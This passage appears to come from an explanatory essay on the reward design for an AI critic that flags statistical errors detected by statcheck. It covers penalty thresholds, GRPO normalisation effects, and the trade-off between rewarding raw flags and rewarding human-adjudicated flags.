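For a possible material flaw, v and c are both 1, so the critic should flag it when more than 50% sure. For a possible slip, such as a typo, v is only 0.2, so the threshold rises to 1/1.2, or about 83%. The critic should clear a flag if the chance of a material flaw is below about 17%. If the discrepancy can only be benign or a slip, it should clear the flag when the chance of a slip is below 50%.

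Often the critic won't know how serious an error would be. The average reward for an allegation is then

P(material flaw) + 0.2 × P(slip) − P(benign) − 0.2 × P(undetermined).

Suppose one flag has a 40% chance of being a material flaw, a 40% chance of being a slip and a 20% chance of being benign. An allegation would earn 0.28 on average, so the critic should make it. A second flag has an 80% chance of being a slip and a 20% chance of being benign. It has the same 80% chance of marking a real error, but an allegation would lose 0.04 on average, so the critic should not make one.

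A developer who wants fewer false accusations can raise the penalty for them. With a penalty of 3, the threshold for flagging a material flaw is 75%, and with a penalty of 9 it is 90%. A high penalty may suit a critic whose reviews are public, where a false allegation can damage someone's reputation, while a lower one may suit a private tool that authors run before submission.

But a high penalty can teach a new critic to raise no objections. Even with a penalty of 1, objecting to all 60 flags loses points, so a critic that can't yet tell the flags apart scores best by objecting to none. It then stops making the allegations it could learn from. With a starting penalty of 0.2, the same objections would earn 8 points, and the developer could raise the penalty as the critic improves. The developer could also train the critic first on written examples of correct allegations and explanations.

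The training algorithm can also undo the grading. Suppose two of four reviews report an error and the other two report nothing. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0 if the error is a material flaw, and 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0 if it is a slip. After GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, both sets become +1, +1, −1 and −1. The slip then counts as much as the material flaw, and the threshold for reporting it drops from 83% towards 50%. Gupta and Joshi mention a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out this division and would preserve the difference.

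It would be safer for the developer to neither reward nor penalize a claim without a matching flag until someone has adjudicated it. Penalizing all such claims would teach the critic to ignore tables and unusual formats, where statcheck misses errors.

### The case for raw flags

The best argument for raw flags is that people can't check the whole literature. Before statcheck, researchers looked for inconsistent p-values by hand, which took a "huge amount of time", according to *Making error detection easier*, a 2015 Retraction Watch guest post by one of the program's developers. Even with statcheck, a person has to finish the check by reading the paper, which *Statistical Errors in Primary Studies* describes as an obstacle to checking many papers.

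In the same post's small pilot, a meta-analysis of all the studies gave an average effect of 0.22. Leaving out the studies with an inconsistency raised it to 0.55. If some of those inconsistencies were benign or trivial, the exclusion would have removed sound evidence and changed the result for no good reason.

A second argument is that statcheck applies the same rules to every paper. Chemical Processing's *Sloppy Statistics Mar Papers* quotes Nuijten as saying that the developers never expected it to match a manual search. They wanted an "unbiased tool" to indicate how common errors are in a large sample. Raw flags can serve that purpose well. If a hand-checked sample shows that 43% of flags are false, a researcher can adjust the overall estimate without knowing which flags are false. But a reward depends on whether each result is judged correctly, so an accurate overall estimate isn't enough.

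A consistent checker also repeats its mistakes. According to Böschen, statcheck's 2023 update fixed none of the numerous bugs he had reported in 2021. A bug that stays in the program trains the critic on the same error each time, whereas human adjudicators may notice that the same explanation keeps coming up.

The argument about human bias is partly right, because a program's flags don't depend on whether the author is a rival or a friend, while people who adjudicate flags can have interests of their own. But statcheck still disadvantages some kinds of research, because it flags papers that print corrected p-values beside uncorrected degrees of freedom. A developer can reduce human bias by hiding the authors' names and having two people judge a sample of the flags independently. Raw flags have no comparable fix, because the program doesn't have the information that would clear them.

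*Is the future of peer review automated?* (2022) says that automated tools can screen many papers quickly but can't interpret a paper in context. A developer can divide the work in a similar way, running statcheck on as many papers as possible to find candidate errors and rewarding the critic only for the flags that someone has checked.
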